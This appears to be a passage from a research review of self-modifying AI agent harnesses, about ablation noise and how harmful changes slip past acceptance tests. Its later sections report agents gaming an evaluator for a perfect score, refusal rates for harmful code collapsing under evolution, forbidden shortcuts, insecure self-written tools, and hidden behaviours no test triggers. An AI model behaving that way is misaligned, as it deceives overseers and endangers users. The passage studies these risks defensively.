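| PaperQA2, scientific literature (LitQA2) | 18 | 61.40% | 56.14%, with 15 left | 21.93% |
| LIFE-harness, airline customer service | 44 | 83.33% | 83.33%, with 27 left | 78.33% |
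| LIFE-harness, retail customer service | 48 | 75.00% | 82.50%, with 43 left | 75.83% |
| agentfold, online shopping | 23 | 76.10% | 75.96%, with 14 left | 62.25% |

The figures are success rates, except for shopping, where they are the average share of the correct products and coupons in the agent's basket. Removing all the modules still leaves the basic code that runs the agent and, in some cases, the task's own tools. The retail agent, for example, can still look up and change orders.

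OpenHands performed best with 24 of its 27 modules removed, and that version used 27% fewer tokens than the complete one. PaperQA2 performed best with all its modules in place. Removing many modules from the other harnesses had little visible effect, so how much of a harness is redundant depends on the harness and the task.

Modules that don't affect the score can still use many tokens. In one shopping task, agentfold found the correct products and then made 26 more searches and 26 product queries because of an instruction to look for cheaper alternatives. Without that instruction, it chose the same products with 74% fewer tokens. In one GAIA task, the model had to count the books in a library list, and OpenHands gave it descriptions of 64 skills, none of which it needed. In an evolved harness, an acceptance test based only on success would treat both modules as neutral.

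### Are the gains larger than the noise?

For OpenHands, the complete harness succeeded in 53 of 180 trials and the version with three modules in 63, a gain of 5.6 percentage points. If the trials were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.9 points, so the gain could easily be luck. This calculation is rough because each task was tried three times and both versions faced the same tasks. The version with three modules was also the best of eight reduced versions, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to favor a lucky one.

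None of the eight scored below the complete harness, but this is weaker evidence than eight independent comparisons would be, because all eight use the same 53 successes. If the complete harness was unlucky, every reduced version looks better by comparison. The drop to 14.44% is harder to attribute to chance, since it is about three and a half standard errors below the complete harness. The last three modules were web search, a tool for fetching web pages, and the ability to delegate work to other agents, and at least one of them was evidently useful.

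The retail results show how large the noise can be. With one trial per task, the complete harness succeeded on 67.5% of 40 tasks and the version without any modules on 85.0%. With three trials per task, the figures were 75.0% and 75.8%. The gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.8, even though the model ran at temperature zero, which is meant to make its output repeatable.

Even the averages over three trials could hide real losses. If we again assume that the trials are independent, the retail figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 12. Gao and colleagues describe the performance of many reduced harnesses as comparable to that of the complete ones. This is a fair description of the averages, but it does not show that the missing modules had no effect. Suppose a harness that succeeds about 30% of the time contains a retry loop that lowers its success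 rate by 2 points. Each version would need around 4,000 independent trials for a difference of that size to be twice its standard error.

The tests of single modules have another problem. Gao and colleagues compared each version that lacked one module with the median result of all such versions on each task, rather than with the complete harness. If every version passes a certain task 70% of the time, the median is almost certain to be a pass, so a version with a 70% chance looks worse than the median even if its missing module did nothing.

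This seems to have happened in retail. The reference passed 85% of the development tasks, and the 48 versions averaged 79%. Of those versions, 44 scored below the reference. The test marked 13 modules as important to performance. Yet the agent succeeded on 72.5% of the validation tasks with only those 13 modules, and on 75.8% without them.

### Modules that cover for each other

Removing modules one at a time can also make a necessary function look redundant. PaperQA2 has a tool that gathers evidence from papers, and a backup that gathers evidence automatically if the agent tries to answer without any. On the development tasks, the agent succeeded 38% of the time without the tool and 32% without the backup, both within the usual range for that harness. In one run that the researchers inspected, the backup produced an answer after the agent failed to collect evidence.

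In the group removals, the researchers removed the backup first. Two steps later, they removed the tool together with the workflow instructions and the completion tool, which lets the agent submit its answer and stop. Success fell from 52.63% to zero, probably because the agent had lost both ways to gather evidence, although the other two removals may have contributed. With no modules at all, success was 21.93%, because the agent then answered each question directly in a single call to the model.

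When the researchers removed only the completion tool, success on the development tasks rose to 80%, compared with 42% or less for every other single removal, and the agent used about a million tokens per task. In one inspected run without the tool, the agent kept searching and writing new answers until it reached its limit, and this extra work may have improved its answers. The study did not test this removal by itself on the validation tasks. If the result holds, the tool reduces accuracy but saves money, so whether it is harmful depends on whether accuracy or cost matters more.

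### Redundant does not mean hitchhiked

Gao and colleagues attribute the size of harnesses to repeated patching, in which each new requirement or failure leads to another instruction, tool or check. People do much of this patching. When someone adds a reminder after a failure, they choose it for its intended effect, so it is not a case of hitchhiking, even if a stronger model later makes the reminder redundant.

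Other modules are redundant only because of the benchmark. OpenHands is a platform for software agents, and the 24 modules that it could do without on GAIA include guidance on version control, pull requests and code quality. An agent that answers general questions has little use for this guidance, but one that maintains software might need it.

LIFE-harness is closer to an evolved system, because it adapts the harness in response to recurring failures. But its removal tests measure only what each module contributes now. To establish that a module hitchhiked, we would need a record of everything changed in the edit that introduced it, and a test showing that one of the other changes, not the module, raised the score when the edit was accepted.

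## How do harmful changes get past an agent's acceptance test?

The best-known agent that rewrites its own code is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Nobody can prove that about a typical edit to a language-model agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on a coding benchmark instead.

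The algorithm starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files, and it stores usable versions of the agent in an archive. In each of 80 iterations, it picks a parent from the archive. A version's chance of being picked is roughly proportional to its score and falls as it has more working children, but never reaches zero. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature, and adds it to a copy of its code.

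On SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from open-source Python projects, the new version first attempts 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140. But to pass the acceptance test and enter the archive, a version only has to run and still be able to edit code. Its score matters mainly when the algorithm picks the next parent.

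The best version solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results come from an earlier generation of models. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a related method to raise a newer model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%.

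The SWE-bench agent also did better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that wasn't used in the search, solving 59.5% of the tasks compared with 19.0% for the initial agent. This is good evidence that the agent as a whole was better, but it doesn't show that every change helped.

Two versions in the winning lineage, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that required each version to beat its parent would have rejected both and lost all their descendants. Zhang and colleagues treat such versions as stepping stones towards later improvements. They may also have contained harmful changes that hitchhiked with those improvements, or they may have been unlucky in the test. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but removing the changes from the final version could.

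### Where linkage enters

Each child starts with a copy of its one parent's whole codebase, so linkage is complete. A harmful change can enter the archive without an accompanying benefit and start to hitchhike later, when a descendant of that agent adds a useful feature. The same thing can happen in Good and Desai's model of microbes, where a beneficial driver mutation can arise in an individual that already has the harmful passenger.

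The archive does not separate changes made in the same edit. If one edit added both the search tool and the retry loop, the algorithm can return to the archived version from before the edit, but that version has neither. Keeping only the tool requires another edit. The Mendel Gödel Machine partly avoids this problem by letting a failing agent study how an agent from another lineage attempted the same task. The failing agent can then write its own version of the useful behaviour without copying the other agent's files.

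Even an acceptance test that requires a higher score can let harm through by three routes:

- **Bundling.** The harmful change arrives with a larger gain, as the retry loop did.
- **Noise.** The new version is worse but has a lucky test.
- **Blind spots.** The harm affects something the evaluator doesn't measure, such as running costs, error logs or tasks outside the benchmark.

An evaluator with a blind spot doesn't penalise the harmful changes it can't detect, but that alone doesn't make them spread. Such a change may still need to be accepted along with a beneficial one, or to get a high test score by chance, unless it is a side effect of the improvement itself.

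### How often does a worse version score higher?

Suppose a parent solves 50% of tasks on average and its child solves 47%. If each attempts *n* tasks once, and all the outcomes are independent, the difference in the number solved has a mean of −0.03*n* and a variance of

n · (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.47 × 0.53) ≈ 0.5n

For 60 tasks, the child solves 1.8 fewer on average, but the standard deviation is 5.5. A normal approximation gives these probabilities:

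| Tasks, each run once | Worse version scores higher | Scores tie |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 12% |
| 60 | 34% | 7% |
| 200 | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 1% |

If a coin toss settles ties, the worse version wins 37% of the time on 60 tasks and still wins 27% of the time on 200, a surprisingly small improvement.

Choosing the top scorer among several children makes the problem worse. If ten children are all truly 3 points worse than their parent, the top scorer will still outscore the parent by about 7 points on average on a 60-task test.

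The table assumes every task is about as uncertain as a coin toss. In practice, both versions usually attempt the same tasks, and many of those are easy or hopeless for both. Suppose both versions always solve 20 of the 60 tasks and never solve another 20. On the remaining 20, the parent succeeds 50% of the time and the child 41%, so the child is still 3 points worse overall. The child then scores higher than the parent only about 23% of the time, because the other 40 tasks add no noise. Running every task five times cuts this to about 9%.

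Repeated runs give a better estimate of performance on those 60 tasks, but they cannot reveal harm on other tasks. They also cannot separate the effect of the search tool from that of the retry loop when the two are bundled into one change.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a lucky score increases a version's chance of becoming a parent, although a version doesn't need one to enter the archive. The extra 140 tasks reduce this advantage, but only for versions near the top of the archive.

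### Sixteen evolved agents

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of what self-modifying agents gain and lose. It tested four methods of evolving a harness (AHE, HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA) on two harnesses, MiniSWE and Codex. The methods could edit MiniSWE's source code, but with Codex they could change only prompts, skills, settings and other code around a fixed program. Each method evolved each harness on two benchmarks, τ³-Banking (97 customer-service tasks) and Terminal-Bench 2 (89 command-line tasks). This made 16 lineages, all using GPT-5.4.

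AHE and HyperAgents initially keep any valid version that completes its evaluation. GEPA first requires a new version to beat its parent on a batch of training tasks, while A-Evolve requires it to do so on about 20 validation tasks.

Wang and colleagues ran the initial and final agents eight times on every task. They call the average success rate reliability, and they count a task as covered if the agent solved it at least once in eight runs. The table shows the change in reliability in percentage points, followed by the numbers of covered tasks gained and lost. AGE, in the last column, is their revised version of A-Evolve, based on the results.

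| Setting | AHE | HyperAgents | A-Evolve | GEPA | AGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | +5.4 (15, 4) | +5.2 (13, 10) | −1.2 (7, 6) | +0.8 (10, 6) | +6.6 (13, 2) |
| Banking, Codex | +5.9 (12, 6) | +6.6 (11, 2) | −2.2 (9, 8) | −0.8 (6, 9) | +7.9 (15, 5) |
| Terminal, MiniSWE | +4.4 (4, 3) | +1.8 (3, 4) | +2.1 (2, 2) | +2.7 (4, 2) | +5.9 (5, 2) |
| Terminal, Codex | +2.1 (5, 4) | +2.7 (2, 5) | −2.0 (1, 3) | −1.8 (2, 5) | +3.5 (3, 1) |

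Reliability rose in 11 of the 16 original lineages, and coverage rose in ten. But all 16 agents gained some covered tasks and lost others. In total, they gained 106 and lost 79. The HyperAgents version of MiniSWE became 5.2 points more reliable on banking tasks but lost ten tasks that the initial agent had covered.

### How many of the losses are real?

Some of this turnover must be chance, because the coverage measure is sensitive to rare successes. An agent that solves a task on 10% of its runs has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight. If a benchmark contained 20 such tasks, an unchanged agent tested twice would appear to gain about five tasks and lose about five. The gains and losses in all 16 agents are therefore weaker evidence of real damage than they seem. Wang and colleagues also found that some overall trends on the banking tasks differed between the first four runs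 and the last four.

Changes in the number of successes per task are more informative. On one database-recovery task, the initial Codex agent never succeeded, and the version that GEPA evolved succeeded seven times in eight. If the two agents were equally good, the chance that all seven successes would come from the evolved agent is about 1 in 1,430. In the logs, the initial agent lost the original file while inspecting it, whereas the evolved agent copied it first.

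The evidence for some losses is weaker. On one banking task, successes fell from five to zero after evolution with AHE. In the runs the researchers compared, the initial agent completed all the customer's requests, while the evolved agent stopped after opening a checking account. By the same calculation, the probability that all five successes would come from the initial agent by chance is 1 in 78. Such a result is unsurprising among 97 tasks, especially since the researchers looked for the largest changes.

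A-Evolve's results show how noise can let changes pass an acceptance test. Each version had to beat its parent's score on a single run of the validation tasks. When the researchers ran those tasks eight times, the final version did slightly worse than the initial agent in three of the four settings. The differences are small enough that these versions may have been no worse on those tasks, but the improvement that got them accepted did not show up in the repeated runs. Across all tasks, three of the four final versions were less reliable than the initial agent.

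The study also found changes in qualities the search did not reward. Eight of the 11 agents that became more reliable also cost more per task. On Terminal-Bench, the Codex agent evolved with HyperAgents gained 2.7 points of reliability, while its average cost per attempt rose from $0.89 to $1.11.

Evolution had both good and bad side effects on benchmarks that were not used to select changes. Seven of the eight agents that had evolved on banking tasks covered fewer tasks than the initial agent in a broader customer-service set. Seven of the eight that had evolved on Terminal-Bench covered more tasks on a different coding benchmark, but all four MiniSWE agents became less reliable there.

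An agent's score and its performance on unseen tasks can also diverge during a run. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, evolved agents that write mathematical proofs and tested selected versions on problems not used in the search. Success on those problems rose from 12.7% to 45.1%, but not steadily, because selection rewarded performance on other problems. A proof checker verified every solution, so the agents could not gain by submitting false proofs. Even a strict evaluator can miss losses if its tasks are too few or too narrow.

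### Which losses could be hitchhiking?

The turnover counts compare only the first and last versions of a lineage, so they cannot identify hitchhikers. They do not show which edit caused a loss, or whether that edit also contained a separate change that raised the score.

Hitchhiking could plausibly explain the ten tasks lost by the HyperAgents version of MiniSWE, because a harmful change could have been accepted along with one that made the agent more reliable. The gain in reliability is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. But a single change may have caused both gains and losses. For example, an instruction to check every step could help with complicated requests but make the agent run out of time on others. The losses would then be side effects of a helpful change, rather than the result of a separate harmful one.

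Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarnessBench*, show that additions can do harm just by being present. They expanded agents' harnesses in stages, keeping everything that earlier tasks needed. Performance on those tasks fell by 12.1% when they added tools, 13.8% when they added skills and 46.4% when they added specialist agents that a lead agent could delegate to. The agents did not choose these additions, so this isn't evidence of hitchhiking. But it suggests that an unneeded tool that arrives with a useful change can lower an agent's performance even if the agent never uses it.

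Five of the 16 agents in *Beneath the Surface* were less reliable at the end than at the start. Hitchhiking is a poor explanation for their overall decline, because the harmful changes would have been accepted alongside larger improvements, leaving the agents better overall. The harmful changes more likely passed the test by luck, although an agent could have improved on the tasks used for selection and declined on the rest.

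### Changes that alter each other's value

Wang and colleagues came closer to separating carriers from hitchhikers by testing groups of changes from eight of the evolved agents. They identified two groups of functionally related changes in each agent and added one group at a time to the initial agent. For comparison, they also tested the initial agent with a generic reminder to check its tools and verify its results. The agent was more reliable with 15 of the 16 groups than with the reminder.

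Four of the comparisons involved banking agents:

| Method and harness | Initial agent | With group A | With group B | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE, MiniSWE | 27.4% | 28.2% | 32.1% | 32.9% |
| HyperAgents, MiniSWE | 27.4% | 34.4% | 32.0% | 32.6% |
| AHE, Codex | 30.3% | 29.6% | 34.8% | 36.2% |
| HyperAgents, Codex | 30.3% | 37.2% | 36.5% | 36.9% |

To see whether the effects add up, the researchers subtracted the two separate gains from the joint gain:

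I = (S_AB − S_0) − [(S_A − S_0) + (S_B − S_0)]

Here S_0 is the reliability of the initial agent, and the other terms are its reliability with group A, group B or both. A negative value means that the two groups together gain less than the sum of their separate gains. The interaction was −6.3 points for the HyperAgents version of MiniSWE (95% interval −11.7 to −1.2) and −6.6 points for the Codex version (−12.6 to −0.6). The interactions for the two AHE agents were compatible with zero.

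The HyperAgents version of MiniSWE is the same agent that lost ten tasks. Group A consisted of changes to its interface. Group B added 4.6 points to the initial agent but appears to subtract 1.8 from an agent that already has group A, though a difference that small could be noise. If the loss is real, group B is harmful in the final version. Selection could still have favoured group B for its own effect if it arrived before group A, in which case it would resemble a workaround that is no longer needed rather than a hitchhiker. The test can't show which group arrived first because the changes were grouped by what they do, not by when they arrived.

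The opposite pattern appeared in the HyperAgents version of Codex on Terminal-Bench. Its reliability rose from 69.9% to 72.6%, but adding just one group of changes to the initial agent lowered reliability, to 69.1% with one group and 68.0% with the other. A test of each group alone might have rejected both. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the banking agents because the differences are small and the complete agent may contain changes outside the two groups.

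### What stricter admission rejected

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a stricter rule would keep better versions. They took four versions from each of the 16 lineages: the initial agent, the one the search chose as best, the last valid one, and one from near the middle of the run. They applied both the methods' original rules and the stricter one to these versions.

Under the stricter rule, a version had to have a higher average score than the current one and an average regression of no more than 0.05. The average regression was the drop in success rate on each task, with improvements counted as zero, averaged over all tasks. The rule used two runs of 19 or 20 tasks. Eight runs of a separate set of tasks then showed which version was really best.

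The original rules kept the best version in 15 of 16 cases, and the stricter rule kept it in six. In three of the 16 cases, the best version was the initial agent, which both rules always kept. In the other 13, the original rules kept the best version 12 times and the stricter rule three times. In most cases, though, the original rules kept all four versions, which guaranteed keeping the best one but makes it harder to pick out later. On the study's score that adjusts for the number of versions kept, the stricter rule did better for Codex and the original rules did better for MiniSWE.

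Noise probably explains some of the rejections. Suppose an agent passes 6 of 20 tasks half the time, at random, and always gets the same result on each of the other 14. If it is compared with an identical copy of itself, with two runs per task, the copy will show an average regression of 0.056, which is over the limit. The measure counts only losses, so random gains do not cancel them. A limit on regression can therefore reject harmless versions unless each task is run many times.

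Wang and colleagues also gave each of the 16 final agents three chances to produce an improved version by the same method. In all four settings, the highest-scoring agent was not the one whose children improved most. For MiniSWE on banking tasks, every agent's children scored lower on average than their parent, and the smallest average drop was 2 points.

AGE revises the A-Evolve algorithm in four places. When several parents have the same score, it prefers the one that fails the fewest tasks that the initial agent solved. It diagnoses failures from records of what the agent did, without using the benchmark's verdicts. It requests one coherent change at a time, together with whatever that change depends on. It accepts a new version that scores higher than its parent, or that has the same score at a lower cost.

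AGE had the highest reliability in all four settings. It also lost fewer tasks than A-Evolve in three of them and the same number in the fourth. But each of its four agents still lost between one and five covered tasks. The comparison with A-Evolve tests the four revisions only as a bundle, so it can't separate their effects. With one run per setting, some of the difference could also be luck.

### Limits on regression from one version to the next

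Some systems build a limit on losses into the acceptance test. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, describe one that evolved the harness of Monet, Salesforce's own agent. Let Δ_t be the difference between the child's success rate on task *t* and its parent's. The system calculates a net gain and a total regression:

g = Σ Δ_t

R = Σ max(0, −Δ_t)

A child qualifies if *g* is above zero and *R* is no larger than a set tolerance. A language-model verifier then reviews the evidence and can reject the child. If the verifier promotes it, DarwinX tests it again before it can influence later rounds. These tests include tasks that the child's lineage is known to solve.

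Small losses can still add up when each one is within the tolerance. Suppose a child learns to solve one new task every time but drops from 100% to 90% on three old ones. Its net gain is 0.7 tasks and its regression is 0.3. If this happens to different tasks in each of ten generations, the final version has lost the equivalent of three tasks. Testing the tasks that the lineage can solve should catch larger losses, but an agent whose success rate on a task has fallen to 90% still passes five runs out of five 59% of the time.

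On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Monet's score rose from 75.5% to 83.2% with GPT-5.5. Of the 88 tasks with paired results, 36 improved, 43 stayed the same and nine got worse, six of them by at least 10 points. Some of the nine declines may be noise. The overall gain may not come entirely from the harness, because the initial agent ran at the model's default effort setting and the evolved one ran at high effort.

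On a second benchmark, TerminalWorld, the score on the tasks used during evolution rose from 50.5% to 100%, but the number of tasks solved in a set of 41 unseen ones rose only from 25 to 28. Four specialised versions that had scored well during the search solved 24, 25, 26 and 27 of the unseen tasks, so one did slightly worse than the unevolved agent.

In a web-browsing experiment, an agent used fewer forbidden shortcuts after evolution, although avoiding them was not rewarded. An audit found that the initial agent had used such shortcuts, which included altering an application's data directly, in 293 of its 1,260 attempts, while the evolved agent had used them in 17. A language model scored the attempts during evolution, and the audit's results did not influence selection. The researchers caution that safeguards in the software may have contributed to the drop.

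HarnessX, another system from 2026, also checks for losses on previously solved tasks. In their comparison of methods, Zhang and colleagues credit it with limiting regression but only partly allowing for noise. Self-Harness uses a simpler rule that requires the average score to rise on at least one of two task sets and fall on neither. This rule can also accept changes that worsen performance on some tasks, because gains on others can keep the average from falling.

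### When do gains outweigh many small losses?

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, ask how large a gain has to be to make up for possible losses. Let *Z* be the current agent's failure rate. Let *L* be how much a new version adds to overall performance through changes on tasks where the agent fails, and let *δ* be the largest average change, up or down, that the rule allows on tasks where it succeeds. The overall improvement is then at least

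L − (1 − Z)·δ

If the agent fails 40% of the time and *δ* is 0.05, losses on the successful tasks could lower the overall score by up to 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 3 points. If gains on the failed tasks add 5 points to the overall score, the net improvement is at least 2 points.

An acceptance test has only estimates of these quantities. The Two-Gate rule requires the estimated gain to reach a threshold *τ* and the estimated change on successful tasks to stay within *δ*. It then subtracts allowances for error, written ε, and requires the remainder to be positive:

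τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)·(δ + ε_D) > 0

The Two-Gate rule treats the whole permitted change as a loss, even when a version loses almost nothing, so it cannot confirm further progress once the agent is good enough. If every task either succeeds or fails, *δ* is 0.05 and the errors add up to 0.10, the rule cannot accept anything once the success rate reaches about 86%. A second rule, Measured-margin, subtracts the version's own estimated losses instead, so it can confirm some improvements that Two-Gate cannot.

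Under the theory's assumptions, the guaranteed gains from accepted versions add up, so small losses cannot outweigh them in the average, however many updates there are. The probability that this guarantee fails is limited. Cai and colleagues also derive a much weaker guarantee for individual tasks, an upper limit on how much performance on them can change over all the accepted updates, averaged across tasks. With the figures in the first example, a threshold of 0.05 and no measurement error, this limit exceeds 1 after two updates. A success rate can't change by more than 1, so the limit no longer restricts anything, and one group of users could keep losing while the overall average rises.

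A strict validation rule accepted only two of the 288 harness changes a model proposed for DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. In three fresh runs of each version on separate tasks, about a third of the 288 appeared to meet the target. Many of those estimates are uncertain, but further analysis of one rejected version supported a real gain of at least 5.6 points on those tasks. The rule had rejected it because the lower bound on its gain on failed tasks was 3.8 points, below the required 5.

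## Could a hidden unwanted behaviour persist in self-modified code?

An acceptance test based on success rates can reject only harm that lowers success on its own tasks. Suppose the edit that added the search tool also added a clean-up routine, which deletes the user's files when the disk is nearly full. The benchmark runs on machines with plenty of free space, so the routine never runs during a test. Such cases give rise to a worry about self-modifying agents in general:

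1. An agent sometimes writes code with an unwanted behaviour.
2. The behaviour does not appear on the evaluated inputs, so to the evaluator it is a neutral change.
3. The code responsible for it is linked to a useful change.
4. Later versions copy that code along with everything else.
5. As the program grows, the behaviour becomes harder to find.

If all five premises hold, an unwanted behaviour could spread to every later version and stay there unnoticed. The behaviour is hidden only in the sense that no test triggers it, and the argument does not require an agent to conceal anything.

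### Agents that write insecure tools

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents create insecure tools and later reuse them. They wrote 25 test cases, each aimed at a different kind of security weakness, and gave the agent two similar tasks in each. The first task was harmless, and the agent could write a tool for it and save the tool for reuse. In the second, a careless solution could do damage. For example, the first task might be to unpack an archive into a folder, and the second to unpack an archive containing a file path that leads outside the folder. A tool that doesn't check for such paths would work on the first archive, so the first task wouldn't reveal the flaw.

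A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the agent had acted unsafely in the second task. Across eight models, the unsafe rate ranged from 56% to 76% and averaged 65.5%. The "over 76%" in the paper's introduction is the highest result. The saved tool was itself insecure in 24% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. In the other unsafe cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check.

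The differences between models are uncertain, because each case accounts for 4 percentage points and the judge was also one of the models tested, the one that came out safest. Shao and colleagues built the cases around known weaknesses, so the rates do not estimate how often an agent would write an insecure tool in ordinary work. But the experiment is good evidence that agents write flawed tools without any attacker, and that the flaws can go unnoticed the first time the agent uses them. It does not show that the flaws would last, because each tool had only one chance to be reused and there were no later versions.

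A tool can also become harmful without being edited. In another case, an agent wrote a tool that removed a fixed list of details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer data. The list was adequate for that task, but the agent later used the same tool on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

### What the tests leave out

In a survey, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, point out that a passing test checks only selected behaviour. If an unwanted behaviour appears on a fraction *f* of possible inputs, the probability that *n* randomly chosen tests all miss it is

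(1 − f)ⁿ

A benchmark of 200 tasks has an 82% chance of missing a behaviour that appears on one input in 1,000. Testing 80 successive versions on the same 200 tasks hardly helps, because tasks that do not trigger the behaviour in one version are unlikely to trigger it in the next. Even when a task triggers the behaviour, the score may not change. If the clean-up routine deletes files after the agent has submitted a correct answer, the evaluator still records a success.

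Zhang and colleagues, who designed the Darwin Gödel Machine, warn that changes made only to improve benchmark performance could introduce vulnerabilities. They add that self-improvement could amplify the problem over successive generations if the benchmark does not measure qualities such as safety and robustness. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the code changes, and reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. This makes conspicuous harm in their runs unlikely, but monitoring is less likely to catch a flaw that appears only on unusual inputs.

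An agent can get much worse in ways that a search does not measure. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a system that searches for better ways to organise a model's work, to improve an agent's score on programming problems. The initial agent refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code, and the version chosen after 20 iterations refused 5.6%. In a separate experiment, a coding agent drew strategies from its attempts at ordinary programming tasks and saved them in its memory, and its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

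The loss in the AFlow experiment was probably a side effect of the step meant to improve the score, like the slowness of a better search tool, and not hitchhiking. The winning version generated three solutions and used a model to choose among them. That model tended to choose the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request could also be the most harmful one.

Zhang and colleagues report another case, in which an agent evolved by the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure. The flaw itself raised the score, so this was not hitchhiking either. Selection would have favoured the flaw even as a separate edit. Correcting the evaluator would remove that advantage, but a hidden hitchhiker has no advantage of its own to remove, so the evaluator would have to penalise it.

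### How an unwanted behaviour gets a carrier

When an agent copies its whole codebase, the clean-up routine can spread along with the search tool. If the routine had appeared without the search tool in an archive of many equally good versions, it would probably have stayed in one small branch.

Useful code from outside can also bring in unwanted behaviour. Shao and colleagues put malicious code into copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time, and the worst two refused 0.3% of the time. The study measured refusals, so it does not show how often the malicious code worked in a finished tool.

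The process is different when an agent keeps a library of separate skills and copies them individually. *EVOMAL* (2026) describes how bad skills that an agent writes and stores can spread through later ones. The line dies out if each bad skill leads to fewer than one new copy on average, and it can survive if the average is above one. At an average of 0.8, 100 bad skills would leave about 11 after ten rounds, compared with about 620 at an average of 1.2.

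In the experiments, the skills persisted with one model, Gemma 4, but died out with another. Their survival depended on how readily the model copied them and whether the copies still matched later tasks. A skill that spreads this way is not a hitchhiker, because it needs no carrier change. It would be a hitchhiker if it spread only because a useful function in the same file was copied.

### Would later edits erode it?

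The best reason to doubt that hidden behaviours persist is that selection does not maintain them. The acceptance test will probably reject an edit that breaks the search tool, because the agent's score falls, but it may well accept one that breaks the clean-up routine, because the score stays the same. Over enough edits, the routine should therefore stop working.

If each accepted edit disables the routine with probability *d*, its chance of surviving *J* accepted edits is

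(1 − d)ᴶ

With *d* at 5%, the routine has a 60% chance of surviving ten edits but less than a 1% chance of surviving 100. A behaviour that needs several pieces of code is more fragile. If it needs four pieces, each with an independent 5% risk per edit, its chance of surviving ten edits is 13%.

Classical genetic programming supports the objection. A complicated unwanted behaviour in a constant-output branch of one of Langdon's trees would probably not have lasted long, because crossover kept changing the code there.

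However, a language model does not edit at random. It may copy most of a program exactly and change only the part it intends to improve. Some unwanted behaviours also come from missing code, which cannot erode. If a tool is dangerous because it lacks a check, damage to the existing code is unlikely to add one, so the flaw remains until a person or a later edit does.

### How faithfully do models copy neutral details?

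In *What Survives Self-Evolution*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well neutral details survive rewriting. They wanted to help the owner of a harness prove that someone had copied it and let an algorithm rewrite the copy. Their test agent searched for objects in a text-based household game, using a table of likely places for each of 61 kinds of object. When several places were about equally likely, a secret key set their order.

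The table raised the agent's success rate from 83.6% to 88.2%, but the order of the nearly tied places had no measurable effect. Because that order was a neutral detail inside a useful component, the experiment is a close test of whether code can carry an unselected feature with it.

Li and colleagues first had models rewrite the file without selection among the results. The second column below gives the proportion of nearly tied pairs that stayed in their original order. The last column is a projection that assumes the same rate of loss with each rewrite.

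| Model and form of edit | Order kept after one rewrite | Projected after ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, whole file | 99.9% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6, whole file | 93% | 48% |
| gpt-6-luna, whole file | 59% | 0.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, whole file | 0.2% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, patches | 96% | 66% |

The figure for gpt-oss-120b is very low because the model usually wrote out a few rows of the table and replaced the others with a comment indicating that they were unchanged. The evolutionary algorithm, GEPA, then stored the abbreviated file as the new version. When the same model submitted patches to the existing file, it kept nearly all the order. How long an unselected detail lasts can therefore depend more on the model and the form of the edit than on the detail itself.

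When Qwen3.6 rewrote whole files, it lost the table 1.7 to 4.9 times as often if the entries were numbers instead of readable names, and it often described the tables it deleted as hard-coded. This kind of editing should remove meaningless leftovers faster than code with an apparent purpose, so the clean-up routine might survive because it looks useful.

### What happened when selection was switched on

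The researchers then ran complete searches and tested the final agents on new games. Among 76 agents whose lineage had accepted at least one rewrite of the file, they could still detect the secret order in 62. The order was detectable in 34 of the 36 agents with one accepted rewrite but in only 28 of the 40 with more. Repeated rewriting seems to erode the order, though differences between models and algorithms explain some of the gap. Five of the 12 failures in the second group involved gpt-oss-120b, while all 14 agents in that group that GEPA evolved with Qwen3.6 kept a detectable order.

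Selection protected useful code only when the test was precise enough. When GEPA compared versions on three games, accepted edits lost the components under study 29 times, close to the 30.2 expected from the models' habits alone. With ten games, losses fell to 14% of the expected number. So a neutral detail inside a useful table gets little protection if the acceptance test cannot reliably detect when the table is lost.

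In the ten-game runs, even a component with no measurable value had some protection from deletion. GEPA accepted only 2 of 19 edits that lost one such component, compared with 27 of 65 that kept it. Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to other damage, since edits that deleted a table often broke the file as well. Linkage protected the component because the evaluator rejected its deletion along with the harmful changes in the same edit.

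A second task gave the opposite result. An agent that helped customers repair their phone service had a checklist whose order encoded a secret key, but the checklist did not measurably improve the agent's success. All 38 accepted edits to the file changed the checklist, and the key was no longer detectable in any agent whose lineage included one of these edits. This fits the erosion objection. However, the checklist was in a part of the file that the model rewrote almost every time, so the checklist's lack of value may not be why the key became undetectable.

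### A flaw that outlasted its reward

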